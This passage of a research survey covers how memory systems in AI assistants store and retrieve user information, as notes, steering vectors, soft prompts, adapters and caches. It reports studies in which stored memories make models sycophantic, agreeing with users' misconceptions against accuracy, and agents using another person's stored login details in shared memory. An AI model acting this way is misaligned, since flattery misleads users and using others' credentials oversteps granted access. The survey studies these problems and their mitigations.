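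The models that avoided misusing memories weren't reliably worse at making good use of them. GPT-4o rarely brought up a memory where it didn't belong, but it failed to make full use of helpful memories in more than half the cases, which suggests that memories mostly had little effect on its replies. Claude Opus 4.5 was fairly good at both. None of the 18 models did well at avoiding undue agreement.

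### Memories that make a model agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. It was a known problem before assistants had memory. Memory can make it persist across conversations, because a belief the user mentioned once can affect later chats even if she doesn't bring it up again.

In a preliminary test for MemSyco-Bench, Xiang and colleagues asked models factual questions, such as whether the Great Wall is visible from space, with and without a memory that pointed to a wrong answer. The memory might be that the user's school taught her it was visible. All three models were less accurate with the memory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell the most, from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of its answers that agreed with the memory rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

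The test puts the memory directly into the prompt, so it doesn't show whether a real memory system would do more harm than the old chat itself. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, compared the two. They took 598 questions on science, medicine and everyday morality, and had one model play a user with a plausible misconception about each and another play the assistant. The model under test then answered the original question with the whole chat in its context, or with only the notes that a commercial memory system had made from it. Their main measure is

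$$\text{sycophancy} = P(y = y^* \mid y^0 = \hat{y})$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the correct answer, $y^0$ is the model's answer with no history, $y$ is its answer with the chat or the notes, and $y^*$ is the wrong answer that the user's misconception supports. The measure counts only questions that the model can answer correctly by itself. These are the rates for GPT-5.2:

| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Morality |
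|---|---|---|
| The whole earlier chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The notes did much more harm than the chat they came from. Other models showed the same pattern, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the chat to 40.2% with Mem0.

Bensal and colleagues blame the step that writes the notes, which picks out short statements from the user's messages and tends to drop the assistant's replies. On their moral questions, Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 notes and 47 tokens per conversation. If a user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects her, the stored note can therefore contain only the claim.

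They tested this explanation by changing the assistant's behavior in the earlier chat. With Zep's notes, sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant had pushed back instead of agreeing, so the notes must have kept some of the pushback. With Mem0, it barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%, but it fell to 6.9% if the user then admitted that she had been wrong. Mem0 evidently records a user's retraction but little of an assistant's correction.

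The results on morality should be read with care, because a user's moral principle is more like a preference than a mistake about chemistry is, and a model might reasonably treat the note as a guide to how this user wants to decide. On science and medicine, where that reasoning doesn't apply, sycophancy was two to three times as high with the notes as with the chat, but stayed below 4% for GPT-5.2.

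The full history can also make replies less accurate. In MemSyco-Bench, the small model Qwen3-8B answered 49.1% of the factual questions correctly with no memory and only 30.6% with the full dialogue in its context. The studies used different models and chats, so it's hard to say why the history did so much more damage in MemSyco-Bench. Still, developers can't count on avoiding sycophancy by replacing the notes with transcripts.

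### What reduces the harm

Showing the model fewer memories can reduce intrusions and undue agreement, but it can also make the model fail when it needs a memory. At its strictest setting, Pulipaka and colleagues' embedding filter cut intrusions from 50% to 0% and undue agreement from 88% to 14%, but it raised the failure rate on items that needed a memory from 20% to 97%.

When a second model chose the memories instead, intrusions fell to 31%, and failures to use a helpful memory rose less, from 19% to 27%. Undue agreement hardly changed, probably because a user's belief about a topic is relevant to a question about that topic, so a filter for relevance lets it through.

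The model therefore needs some guidance on what to use memories for. Pulipaka and colleagues had a program repeatedly rewrite the instructions in response to the model's failures. The resulting instructions were to separate directly relevant memories from the rest and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts. Averaged over five models, they struck a better balance than a prompt that simply discouraged using memories.

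Bensal and colleagues instead changed the notes, by having the memory system take in the assistant's side of the conversation as well or write a summary of the chat in place of isolated statements. According to the paper, recall of facts was as good as before or better, and sycophancy fell substantially, which fits their explanation of its cause.

In *EvoMemState*, Xiang and colleagues use a more elaborate method. Their system keeps every note but also records which notes replace or contradict which others. When it retrieves a note, it follows these links and brings in the connected ones, so a preference arrives together with its reversal. A separately trained model then writes guidance for the assistant on which notes apply to the present request and how much weight to give them. Its reward in training is the improvement that the guidance makes:

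$$R = \text{Score}(\text{reply with guidance}) - \text{Score}(\text{reply without it})$$

On MemSyco-Bench, the method had a sycophancy rate of 31.9% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 35.7% to 63.2% for nine other memory systems. With Qwen3-8B, its rate was 38.0%, compared with 47.8% to 70.5% for the others. The method also made the models better at using memories when they should, unlike a strict filter. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on tasks that call for using memories was 67.6%, compared with 56.2% for the best of the other systems.

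That is progress on both sides of the problem, though a memory still misled the model in about a third of cases. Several of the researchers also built the benchmark, so the system may work better on that benchmark's questions than in ordinary chats.

### When the record and the conversation disagree

Suppose an assistant has stored that a user is vegetarian, and she later asks how long to grill a steak. She may have gone back to eating meat, or she may be cooking for her father. The assistant should answer the question in either case, but it should change the record only if she has gone back to eating meat.

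*Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a voice assistant with an explicit rule for such conflicts. What the user says now overrides older memories, and the current request comes before stored preferences. The assistant can also learn a small profile of the user, which it updates only after several sessions support the change. Under these rules, the assistant would give her the grilling time, and asking about one steak would not change her profile. But the priority rule only helps if the assistant follows it, which someone would have to test.

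Siding with the latest message can also be wrong. Some questions in STALE assume something that, according to information the model already has, is no longer true. For example, a user who has told the assistant about her move to York might absentmindedly ask for a dentist near home in Leeds. Chao and colleagues found that models often accept the outdated assumption. A model that always sided with the latest message would fail these questions, because the earlier information is correct.

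A sensible assistant would treat a plain statement such as "I eat meat again" as probably new information, but would quickly check with the user about an assumption implied by a question, since it may be a mistake.

The retractions in Bensal and colleagues' study show that a user can effectively correct a mistake in the same chat, before the system writes its notes, but not what happens when the mistaken note is already stored and she contradicts it a month later. Most of the conflicts between memory and evidence in MemSyco-Bench aren't about the user. In one, the user has a favorite laptop, but the specifications show that another model is better.

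A direct test would vary the stored record and the conversation separately. Researchers could give a model a record saying that the user is vegetarian or one saying that she eats meat, and pair each with a chat in which she says she is vegetarian, says she eats meat, or doesn't mention her diet. If her statement overrides the record, the record should affect the reply only when she doesn't mention her diet. If the record still changes the reply when she does, the size of the change would show how much weight the model gives the record relative to her statement. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

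## Storing a user as vectors, cached states or weights

Each time an assistant uses a text note about a user, software has to find the note and the network has to process its words again in the context window. A badly chosen note can also make the reply worse. Researchers have therefore tried storing information about the user in forms closer to the numbers the network computes with. Software can add stored vectors to the activations, put them in front of the input, restore saved keys and values, or attach extra weights for one user.

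All of these need access to the inside of the model, so outside researchers again mostly test small open ones.

### Steering vectors for styles and skills

A steering vector acts as a kind of memory when software saves it and adds it to the model's activations again in later sessions. For example, if a user likes a formal tone, a developer can save the vector that separates formal replies from informal ones.

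In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 style preferences in this way on two open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The vectors worked best for preferences that shape a whole reply, such as a formal tone or a step-by-step structure, and poorly for rhymes and screenplays. Many vectors also had less effect on summaries and emails than on the short questions the team had used to make them.

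Combining preferences was harder. With two vectors at once, the average expression of a trait fell by 16 to 40 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and the method. A user who wants short, informal replies with bullet points and no emojis has four preferences, and with four vectors most methods no longer produced the requested styles at all.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, used steering to store an agent's skills. Their software saves activations from both successful and failed attempts at earlier tasks. For a new task, it finds the most similar earlier tasks, computes a direction pointing away from bad attempts or steps and toward good ones, and adds that direction to the model's activations while the agent works. Across four simulated environments, this raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 30.6 to 36.3. Written instructions raised it to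 37.9, and the two methods together raised it to 41.9. Written instructions also beat steering on average in the other two models tested, and the combination again scored highest.

Zhao and colleagues leave facts and preferences about the user to text. Jumle tested whether that division is right.

### Storing a remark as a shift

Jumle's method needs no training. Suppose the user says "I can't stand jazz music."

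1. The software runs an ordinary follow-up, such as "I want to discover some new music", through the frozen model twice. The first run includes the user's remark. The second has a reference text in its place, or nothing.
2. It subtracts the second set of activations from the first and averages the difference over the follow-up's tokens. The result is the shift:

$$\Delta = \sum_t w_t\,(h_t^{\text{with}} - h_t^{\text{ref}})$$

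3. It files the shift under a key, a vector that describes the general situation (here, someone looking for music) and is computed without the remark.
4. In a later chat, it compares the current situation with the stored keys. If the match is close enough, it adds the shift to the activations at three late layers, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$.

The weights $w_t$ add up to one and are larger where the model's next-token prediction was less certain. The later chat doesn't contain the remark, so the remark can affect that chat only through the shift.

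Jumle tested this on Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B with 41 remarks: 12 facts, 15 broad leanings such as being vegetarian, 8 dislikes, and 6 more specific preferences. The predictions and the rules for judging them were fixed before the experiments began.

With the matching step, about 98% of replies to unrelated prompts were identical, token for token, to those without the memory. When Jumle added the shift regardless of the match, only 6% of the smaller model's replies and 10% of the larger one's stayed the same. The failures described next therefore happened in chats where the memory was supposed to act.

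The stored shift worked badly for facts. One prompt asked for a short birthday message to the user's sister, which requires her name. With the fact in context, the two models used it correctly in 96% and 98% of replies. With the stored shift, they did so in at most 15% and 12%. Doubling the shift's strength made the models mention the fact far more often, but mostly in repetitive loops. When asked for the dog's name, the larger model typically began "I Pepper Pepper Pepper" and kept repeating the name.

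The shift didn't help with yes/no questions about the facts either. Without a memory, the models answered "no" to every question, which scored 50% on a balanced set. They scored 94% with the fact in context, but never above 50% with the shift. Jumle also checked which words the stored shift favored at each layer. "Pepper" and the words from the other facts reached the top ten of about 248,000 tokens only in the last sixth of the network. The shift seems to make the models say "Pepper" without storing the information that Pepper is a dog.

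Broad leanings transferred weakly. On a scale from −1 to 1, the shift moved recommendations toward the user's leaning by 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger one, compared with 0.72 and 0.81 when the remark was in context. At twice the strength, the original language-model judge rated 61% and 41% of the replies incoherent. The prediction fixed in advance failed on both models. It required a gain at both strengths and a clear difference from every control, such as a random vector of the same size.

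That failure depends partly on the judge. Jumle later had three language models from other families label the same replies, and the prediction would have passed by their majority vote. The effect was strong for vegetarians, vegans and early risers, but absent for people with celiac disease or lactose intolerance, for whom a bad recipe matters more.

### A dislike that comes back as a like

Jumle stored each dislike in three ways, subtracting a different reference text each time, and this comparison gave the most surprising result. Positive numbers in the table mean that later replies moved away from what the user dislikes.

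| What Jumle subtracted | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite remark ("I'm a huge jazz fan.") | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| The average of similar dislikes (rock, classical music and so on) | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| Nothing but the follow-up itself | −0.25 | −0.31 |

After "I can't stand jazz music", the larger model with the second version of the memory suggested Miles Davis and Bill Evans for cooking.

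Much of this follows from what is subtracted. Subtracting the opposite remark, which is also about jazz, removes the topic and leaves the attitude, while subtracting other dislikes removes the attitude and leaves the topic. When nothing is subtracted, both remain, but Jumle argues that the topic has the stronger effect because language models represent negation weakly. For remarks with a positive form, such as "I'm vegetarian", all three versions pushed in the right direction.

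A user's phrasing could therefore matter a lot. Jumle didn't test "I've stopped eating meat", but it has the same form as "I don't drink alcohol", one of the dislikes in Jumle's study, so a simple version of this memory might make the assistant more likely to suggest meat for Friday's dinner.

Subtracting the opposite avoids the problem, but someone has to write the opposite remark. Jumle's follow-up experiments show that a larger language model can do this, though a system that understands the remark well enough to reverse it could write a note instead. Jumle also reports some success with storing the topic and the attitude separately, as long as the system knows which attitude the user expressed, but detecting that automatically remains unsolved.

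### A fixed average

Jumle's explanation is that a stored shift is a fixed average of an effect that attention works out afresh for each question. The shift itself stays the same whatever the user asks. One way to write the effect of a remark $e$ on a question $q$ is

$$E(e,q) = c(e) + r(e,q)$$

where $c(e)$ is the same for every question and $r(e,q)$ varies. Averaging keeps $c(e)$ and loses most of $r(e,q)$. For "I'm vegetarian", $c(e)$ is large, because the remark pushes nearly every answer about food in the same direction. The name Pepper matters at one point in a few replies, so almost nothing about it is constant except the word.

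The explanation fits both the results and Jumle's separate finding that a model reads a dog's name from the place where the user gave it. As Jumle says, it is an interpretation and not a proof. The method averages over only three follow-ups per remark and acts only at late layers, so a better design might keep more information.

The study is also limited because it tested two small models from one family, and its result about dislikes rests on seven or eight remarks. Language models assigned all the labels. Jumle planned to have humans check them but didn't. Jumle excluded one extra judge because 48% of the replies it credited with using a fact didn't contain that fact. The gap between 15% and 96% is too large for ordinary judging errors to explain, but the result for leanings is less certain.

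### Restored keys and values

If facts have to be somewhere attention can look them up, software could save the keys and values from Monday's chat and load them on Friday. Attention could then find "Pepper" without the network reprocessing Monday's text. Loading the whole cache at the start of the new chat would have the same effect as resending the transcript but take less time.

Restoring only the relevant part of a cache is harder, because a token's keys and values depend on its position and on the text before it. A block cut from the middle of one chat therefore doesn't fit exactly into another. Jumle cites several methods that retrieve stored blocks, adapt them to new positions, or train a model to use them. Jumle lists restored caches as one place where a fact would remain usable, but the study didn't test them as user memory.

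Caches are also large. Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personal Memory*, measured a 3.65-gigabyte cache for a history of about 26,000 tokens in an 8-billion-weight model, or roughly 0.14 megabytes per token. At that rate, "My dog's name is Pepper." would take about a megabyte, compared with 24 bytes as text.

### Soft prompts and user embeddings

Text enters the network as a list of vectors, one for each token. A soft prompt is a set of extra vectors that don't correspond to words. To make one for user $u$, a developer freezes the model, starts with arbitrary vectors $p$, and adjusts them until the model predicts her past data well:

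$$p_u = \arg\min_{p} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_u} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta([p \parallel x]),\,y\big)$$

Here $D_u$ contains examples from the user's history, $x$ is an input, $y$ is what she wrote or chose, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error. The software then puts $p_u$ before her next question, where the model can attend to it as it does to ordinary text.

A user embedding is a vector that summarizes one person's history. A language model can't use such a vector unless it is trained to, so developers add a component that all users share. In one design, developers train a network to turn the embedding into a soft prompt. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) instead learns a compact representation of each user and keeps a shared set of extra weights, called a bridge, alongside the model.

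Das and colleagues combine a private store with a shared reader. Each user has a matrix $M_u$ of memory "slots", about 65,000 numbers in total. A network shared by all users compares the question $x$ with the slots and turns the best matches into soft-prompt vectors:

$$P(x, M_u) = g\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{W_Q e(x)\,(W_K M_u)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) W_V M_u\right)$$

In this formula, $e(x)$ is an embedding of the question, $d$ is a scaling constant, the $W$ matrices are trained, and $g$ is a small network. The same slots therefore produce different soft prompts for different questions. To train the system, the team split each user's history into chunks and adjusted the numbers so that a soft prompt made from one chunk helped the frozen model predict the next chunk.

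They tested it on two benchmarks. PersonaMem has multiple-choice questions about facts and changing preferences of 20 simulated users. LoCoMo has questions about the content of long conversations. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly.

| What the model received | PersonaMem, all questions | Recalling a fact | Reasons for a changed preference | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
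| Full history | 53.3 | 46.6 | 81.8 | 71.1 |
| Search results from the history | 44.5 | 52.7 | 64.9 | 51.4 |
| Notes from LightMem | 41.8 | 44.5 | 54.5 | not given |
| Latent Personal Memory | 48.2 | 35.6 | 80.8 | 33.3 |
| One adapter per user | 44.3 | 33.6 | 74.7 | 33.1 |
| One ordinary soft prompt per user | 31.2 | 33.6 | 53.5 | 31.9 |

Latent Personal Memory did better overall on PersonaMem than the other compact methods. It did nearly as well as giving the model the full history on questions about why a user's preferences had changed, and it did better than the full history when histories were 128,000 tokens long. The paper's headline gain of 8.8% over adapters is relative, and the absolute gain is 3.9 percentage points. The system cut the KV cache to 57 megabytes.

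It did poorly on facts, getting less than half as many LoCoMo answers right as a model given the full history. Das and colleagues suggest adding a separate store for facts. Even the 33.3% is hard to interpret, because the comparison doesn't include a model without memory.

*MemFold* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores. Its system first writes notes relevant to the question, then compresses them into a fixed number of vectors, 256 in the best setting. Reinforcement learning then trains a model to answer from these vectors by rewarding correct answers. With Qwen3-4B, the system scored 84.0% on PersonaMem's shorter histories, compared with 56.0% for an untrained model given the full text. On the longer histories, the system scored 89.4% and the untrained model 4.3%.

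Most of that gain seems to come from the training. In a control experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a model in much the same way but left the notes as text. It scored 69.3% on the shorter histories and 85.5% on the longer ones, compared with 75.4% and 87.9% for the vectors. The shorter test also seems to have only 50 questions, since all of its scores in the main results are even whole percentages, so a gap of six points would be about three questions.

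MemFold also rebuilds the vectors that represent a user for every question instead of storing them. Its stored memory is the text of her history, which the model has to read each time, so deleting a remark from that text would remove it from the vectors too.

### Per-user adapters

An adapter stores information about the user in weights. The usual kind, called LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ alone and adds the product of two much smaller matrices. In the notation of *Aplaud* (2026), a personalized model has

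$$W_u = W_0 + s_1 AB + s_2 A_u B_u$$

where $A$ and $B$ are shared by all users, $A_u$ and $B_u$ belong to one of them, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ set the strengths. When the user opens a chat, the software loads her two matrices, and the network responds differently although her history isn't in the prompt.

*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) introduced this approach as One PEFT Per User (OPPU). According to *PLUME* (2026), OPPU first trains the shared adapter on everyone's data and then a personal one on each user's history. *PLUME* also says that storing an adapter for every user takes a lot of storage, and that an adapter trained on one person's few examples can fit them too closely and do badly on new ones.

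Later methods share more between users. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a method in which users exchange pieces of their adapters and assemble new ones. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes a network that generates an adapter from a user's profile and relevant history, so there is no need to train one for each user.

Adapters can learn a person's habits. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to choose movie tags as a particular person would. Compared with a general tagging adapter, training on the person's own past tags raised accuracy for 19 users by about 18 percentage points in one model and 14 in another. Tagging calls for the same habit every time, so weights can learn it more easily than a fact that comes up once, such as a dog's name.

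### A network with a place for the user

Ordinary language models have no part set aside for the person who wrote the text. HaRT, a small model from 2022, has one. It reads a person's writing in order, in blocks of up to 1,024 tokens, and after each block it updates a vector called the user state:

$$U_i = g(U_{i-1}, H_i)$$

Here $H_i$ is what the network computed from block $i$. The state then affects how the network processes later text by the same person. A system could in principle save the state between sessions.

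Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, tested how well HaRT's user state describes a person by using it to predict writers' average mood, energy, empathy and distress from their essays. Predictions from the state alone had an average correlation of 0.38 to 0.45 with the true scores, depending on the version of HaRT. Averaging HaRT's activations over all of a writer's words gave up to 0.60, compared with 0.53 for the same method with GPT-2, an ordinary model. The user state seems to have helped HaRT interpret a person's words, but on its own it described the person poorly. The tests didn't cover conversations with an assistant or facts about the writers.

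### Why training helps

Jumle's method doesn't adjust its shifts to improve later replies. The trained methods use the model's prediction errors to correct the stored numbers, the part that reads them, or both. Learning to read the vectors matters in MemFold, whose score on the shorter histories fell from 75.4% to 47.9% without the initial training that teaches the model to answer from them.

The trained methods also let the stored information affect each question differently. Steering adds the same vector $\alpha v$ whatever the activations $h$ are, while an adapter adds $A_u B_u h$, which changes with $h$. Attention can draw different information from a soft prompt for each question, and Latent Personal Memory builds a new soft prompt each time. This should help if Jumle's explanation is right.

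It hasn't solved the problem with facts, though. The adapters, soft prompts and latent slots that Das and colleagues tested all did much worse on LoCoMo than a search of the history. They were trained to predict the next chunk of conversation, and a fact that comes up once contributes little to that. Jumle cites another kind of vector memory that does carry facts, and attributes its success to training the model together with the part that reads the memory.

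These studies don't isolate the effect of training, because they used different models and tests. Jumle judged written replies, while PersonaMem has the model choose from a list, which is easier. A cleaner test would be to train soft prompts or adapters on Jumle's 41 remarks and compare them with the shifts on the same prompts.

### When the provider replaces the model

A new model can read an old note about a user, but it may not be able to use an old vector or adapter, because the numbers in these have meaning only inside the network that produced them.

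Phone makers may change the built-in model several times a year, and Chen and colleagues measured how much accuracy a user's adapter loses when that happens. When Qwen3.5-2B replaced Qwen3-1.7B, the number and type of layers changed, so the old adapters no longer fit. Going back to a general adapter lowered users' accuracy on movie tags by 15.4 percentage points. In another upgrade, the structure stayed the same and the old adapters still loaded, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 23% of the previously correct answers became wrong.

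One way to move a user's adapter to a new model is to use the old personalized model as a teacher. The old model tags the user's stored film descriptions, and a new adapter is trained on the new model to match the old model's probabilities for each tag, so the phone doesn't need the tags that the user originally chose. The new adapters were as accurate as the old ones and within 1.7 points of adapters retrained on the original tags. Moving one user's adapter to a 4-billion-weight model took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery on a OnePlus 15.

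In *Don't Start Over*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) did something similar for soft prompts in systems that recommend films, businesses and news. They trained one network to translate every user's old soft prompt into one the new model can use. For about 30,000 Amazon users, the error in predicted star ratings was 0.914 after translation, 0.941 after retraining every prompt, and 1.235 with random vectors. The translation network has 88 million weights and trains on rating data, so it may have beaten retraining partly by learning about ratings in general.

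Both methods have to run while the old model or the old prompts are still available. They also copy mistakes, so if the old adapter learned something false about the user, the new one will probably learn it too.

### Cost, inspection and deletion

The sizes below are approximate and assume two bytes per number. The sizes for soft prompts, latent slots and caches come from tests by Das and colleagues, and the upper figure for adapters comes from Chen and colleagues.

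| Method | Size per user | Can she read it? | How to remove one fact | With a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes | A few kilobytes | Yes | Delete the sentence | Still works |
| Steering vectors | A few vectors per remark | No | Delete that remark's vectors, if stored separately | Make them again from the remarks |
| Latent Personal Memory | 0.13 MB | No | Retrain without it | Retrain |
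| Soft prompt | 4 MB | No | Retrain without it | Retrain or translate |
| Adapter | 15 to 35 MB | No | Retrain without it | Retrain or copy its behavior |
| Saved keys and values | 0.14 MB per token of history | No, unless the text is kept too | Recompute from edited text | Recompute from the text |

At 35 megabytes each, adapters for a million users would take up 35 terabytes, which a large company could afford to store. Keeping them current would be harder. If a user mentions on Monday that they've stopped eating meat, a note about it can be ready within seconds, but an adapter needs another round of training. If that training runs once a week, the assistant may still suggest a dinner with meat on Friday.

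Das and colleagues call their slots interpretable for two reasons. Different users' slots form separate clusters, and users with similar slots had similar conversations, according to a language model that compared four of them. This shows that slots differ from person to person, but it doesn't let a user find the slot that records that she is vegetarian, or tell whether any slot does.

Deletion has a similar problem. A phone can discard a user's original choices and keep the adapter trained on them, but Chen and colleagues warn that the adapter still contains information learned from them. An attacker may be able to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the user asks the company to forget her diet, the company has to retrain the adapter on her other data, which it can do only if it has kept that data.

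The repairs mostly depend on text or other original records. A company that used vectors or adapters would therefore have good reason to keep a readable history as well, which would reduce the savings.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as using notes, summaries, and searches of old chats, files and connected apps. Their descriptions don't indicate that any of these assistants stores a user as a soft prompt, a steering vector or a personal adapter, though the companies don't publish every detail. Phones load adapters onto their built-in models, according to Chen and colleagues, but phone makers and app developers train these adapters, and everyone who uses each feature gets the same one.

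## What ties a stored record to one person

Whether an assistant stores information about a user as notes, vectors or extra weights, software has to choose whose record to load. Deployed assistants normally use the account to identify the record. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* describes memories as "tied to each individual account", and users can't transfer them even to colleagues in the same workspace.

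The notation $\mathcal{M}_u$ for a user's memory store is therefore slightly idealized. What the network receives is

$$p = [\mathcal{M}_a \parallel q]$$

where $a$ is the account that is logged in and $q$ is whatever somebody types. If a vegetarian user's father borrows her laptop and asks for a dinner plan, $q$ comes from him and $\mathcal{M}_a$ still describes her. The network gets both as text and doesn't check who is typing. If he writes "Dad here", it can take the hint, but the software has already loaded her record.

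Even a name in the prompt identifies only the account's owner, who may not be the person typing. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can remember a name the user gives, and it may also use the account name when the chat history setting is on.

Account details can also make a model look better at recognizing people than it is. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can name the author of a text. In an early run through Anthropic's coding tool, Claude quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text the account holder had written. The team then ran nearly all its tests through the API, the interface for developers, to keep such details out of the prompt.

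Group chats need a more explicit link. *MuPPET* (2026), a privacy benchmark for conversations with several people, uses a prompt that assigns the model to one user and lists the other members. The prompt puts stored information about that user and shared information about the group in separate parts.

The account also determines who can correct the record, and that person isn't always the one the record describes. For example, a parent can manage some memory controls on a teenager's linked ChatGPT account.

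### Two people on one account

OpenAI's account sharing policy reserves each account for the person who created it, partly because the service adapts to individual habits. People share accounts anyway. In *ChatGPT Duo Plan for Couples*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asks for a cheaper plan for two because the account they share with their wife has the couple's conversations, memories and preferences "mixed together".

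If two people share an account and one is vegetarian while the other loves steak, the store may contain both facts about "the user". A process that resolves contradictions could easily treat this as one person's change of mind and delete the older note.

Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues (2026), in *AFA*, simulated a shared voice assistant with 15 pairs of invented users. The two users in each pair took turns asking ten questions each. In one condition, GPT-4o got a mixed history and no information about the speaker. In two others, the software gave it the current speaker's own profile and history.

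A reply $y$ counted as correct if it leaned toward the right person's profile $p_c$ more than toward the wrong person's profile $p_w$, after subtracting the similarity of a reference reply $r$:

$$s(y,p_c) - s(r,p_c) > s(y,p_w) - s(r,p_w)$$

Here $s$ measures similarity in meaning. With the mixed history, 35.7% of the 300 replies passed. The pass rate rose to 60.3% with the right profile, and to 61.3% if the software kept updating that profile.

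Al-Ratrout and colleagues treat 50% as chance and conclude that the mixed history pulled replies toward the wrong person. A reply could also fail without any mixing, because a model wrote the reference replies with the right person's profile in view. A bland reply that suited neither person would usually lean less toward the right one than the reference did. Mixing did happen in at least one case, when a rock fan who asked about clothes got advice about pastel hair and floral makeup that came from the other user's chat about Easter.

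Keeping the two people apart accounts for only part of the gain, since the mixed condition also had no profiles. When the system had to build its profiles from conversation alone, the score reached only 41% after 20 turns. Having a good profile to load seems to have mattered at least as much as knowing who was speaking. The team's voice recognition identified the speaker in all 50 test clips, but the clips came from five synthetic voices, and the method doesn't work for typed messages.

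A mix-up can do more harm when the assistant acts for its users. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tested agents whose shared memory contained several people's login details. The agents used someone else's login mainly when the user had none stored for that app and the memory contained exactly one other person's, worded as if it were the user's own. When the user's own details were there too, misuse nearly disappeared. Misuse depended in large part on whether the text connected each credential to its owner. The phrase "the user" doesn't make that connection in a shared memory, because it could refer to any of the people who use it.

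### One person with several accounts

One person can also have two separate records if she uses one ChatGPT account at home and another at work. Unless she merges the accounts, OpenAI keeps their memories separate, so a diet she mentioned at home won't affect the lunch she plans at work.

If a user merges her personal workspace into her employer's business workspace, her conversations and memories move there, OpenAI deletes the personal workspace, and she can't undo the merge. Her employer then has some control over the record. If the workspace owner turns memory off for everyone, members lose their saved memories.

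Some people want more than one record. *MemOS* (2025), which describes the design of a memory system, gives the example of a user who manages tasks at home as a parent and handles contracts at work as a manager. The system keeps separate memories for the two roles under one account. ChatGPT's project-only memory is similar, in that chats inside a project and chats outside it can't draw on each other. This separation is a problem for facts that apply to every role, such as the user being vegetarian.

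### Writing about someone else

Even when the right person is logged in, a saved note can describe someone else. Suppose a user pastes in an email from her father that begins "I've stopped eating meat" and asks for help with a reply. An error-prone note-writing process might save "The user has stopped eating meat" under her account.

*Is it my preference?* (2026) examines how memory systems make this kind of mistake when one conversation is nested inside another. As a check, the researchers have the system label each new entry "my owner" or "other", depending on whom the word "user" refers to in it. These labels would catch the error with the email. But "other" wouldn't identify the father, and a note that he has stopped eating meat could be useful the next time she invites him to dinner.

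Systems also differ in whether the assistant's own conclusions can become entries. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) compared the memory instructions of several assistants and AI companions. GAIA accepts the user's statements as evidence but excludes the assistant's claims, so that a guess about the user isn't later treated as fact. Miru accumulates impressions of the user and of how the relationship is developing. Entries can also come from documents the assistant has read rather than from the user, so the source of each entry needs to be known.

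A complete entry would therefore have at least four parts:

$$m = (\text{content},\ \text{account},\ \text{subject},\ \text{source})$$

For the email, the record would contain the claim "has stopped eating meat", the daughter's account, her father as the subject, and the message he sent as the source. The login supplies only the account, so the process that writes the note has to work out the subject. A mistake there will carry over into every later chat that loads the note.

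### A record that moves

When a user moves to Claude and pastes in her old assistant's list of memories, Claude extracts the key information and stores it as individual entries, according to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*. In *Switch to Claude without starting over*, Anthropic promises a first conversation that "feels like your hundredth".

Google also lets users upload whole chat histories to Gemini, and its *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to do this with chats downloaded from ChatGPT or Claude. A chat history has an advantage over a list of notes because it keeps the original wording and shows who said what.

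The old login doesn't transfer in either case. "The user is vegetarian" referred to one person because the old provider stored it under that person's account, and after the move it refers to whoever owns the new account. If someone pasted in a friend's list by mistake, Claude would presumably treat the friend's preferences as the account owner's.

### When the writing gives the writer away

So far, the network has had no way to tell who was typing. For some people, it can tell from the writing.

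*Language Models Model Us* describes an early case in which a researcher known as janus showed that GPT-4's base model could name the prolific online writer Gwern from a 300-word comment, with 92% confidence. The base model is the version before OpenAI trained it to act as an assistant.

That project's own 2024 tests of GPT-3.5 measured how well it could infer a writer's traits from about 300 words of a dating profile. The model got gender right 86% of the time and ethnicity 82%, compared with 50% and 60% for a baseline that used only how common each group was. It got sexual orientation right 67% of the time, well below the baseline's 93%. Guesses like these narrow down who the writer might be without providing a name.

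In April 2026, journalists began to find that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify them from their writing. Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, reports that it recognized her from unpublished drafts, including some from high school. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) reports that in one test 125 words of a political column were enough, although she was logged out, in incognito mode and not using memory. A stored record therefore can't explain the result. When the columnist Megan McArdle tried the same thing with unpublished fiction and a eulogy, Claude needed between 124 and 1,441 words, according to an account quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026).

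Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, got the same result, although he considers himself a very minor internet personality. When he asked Claude in a separate chat what it knew about him, it replied that it knew nothing. A model may therefore be able to name a writer on request without using that knowledge in an ordinary conversation.

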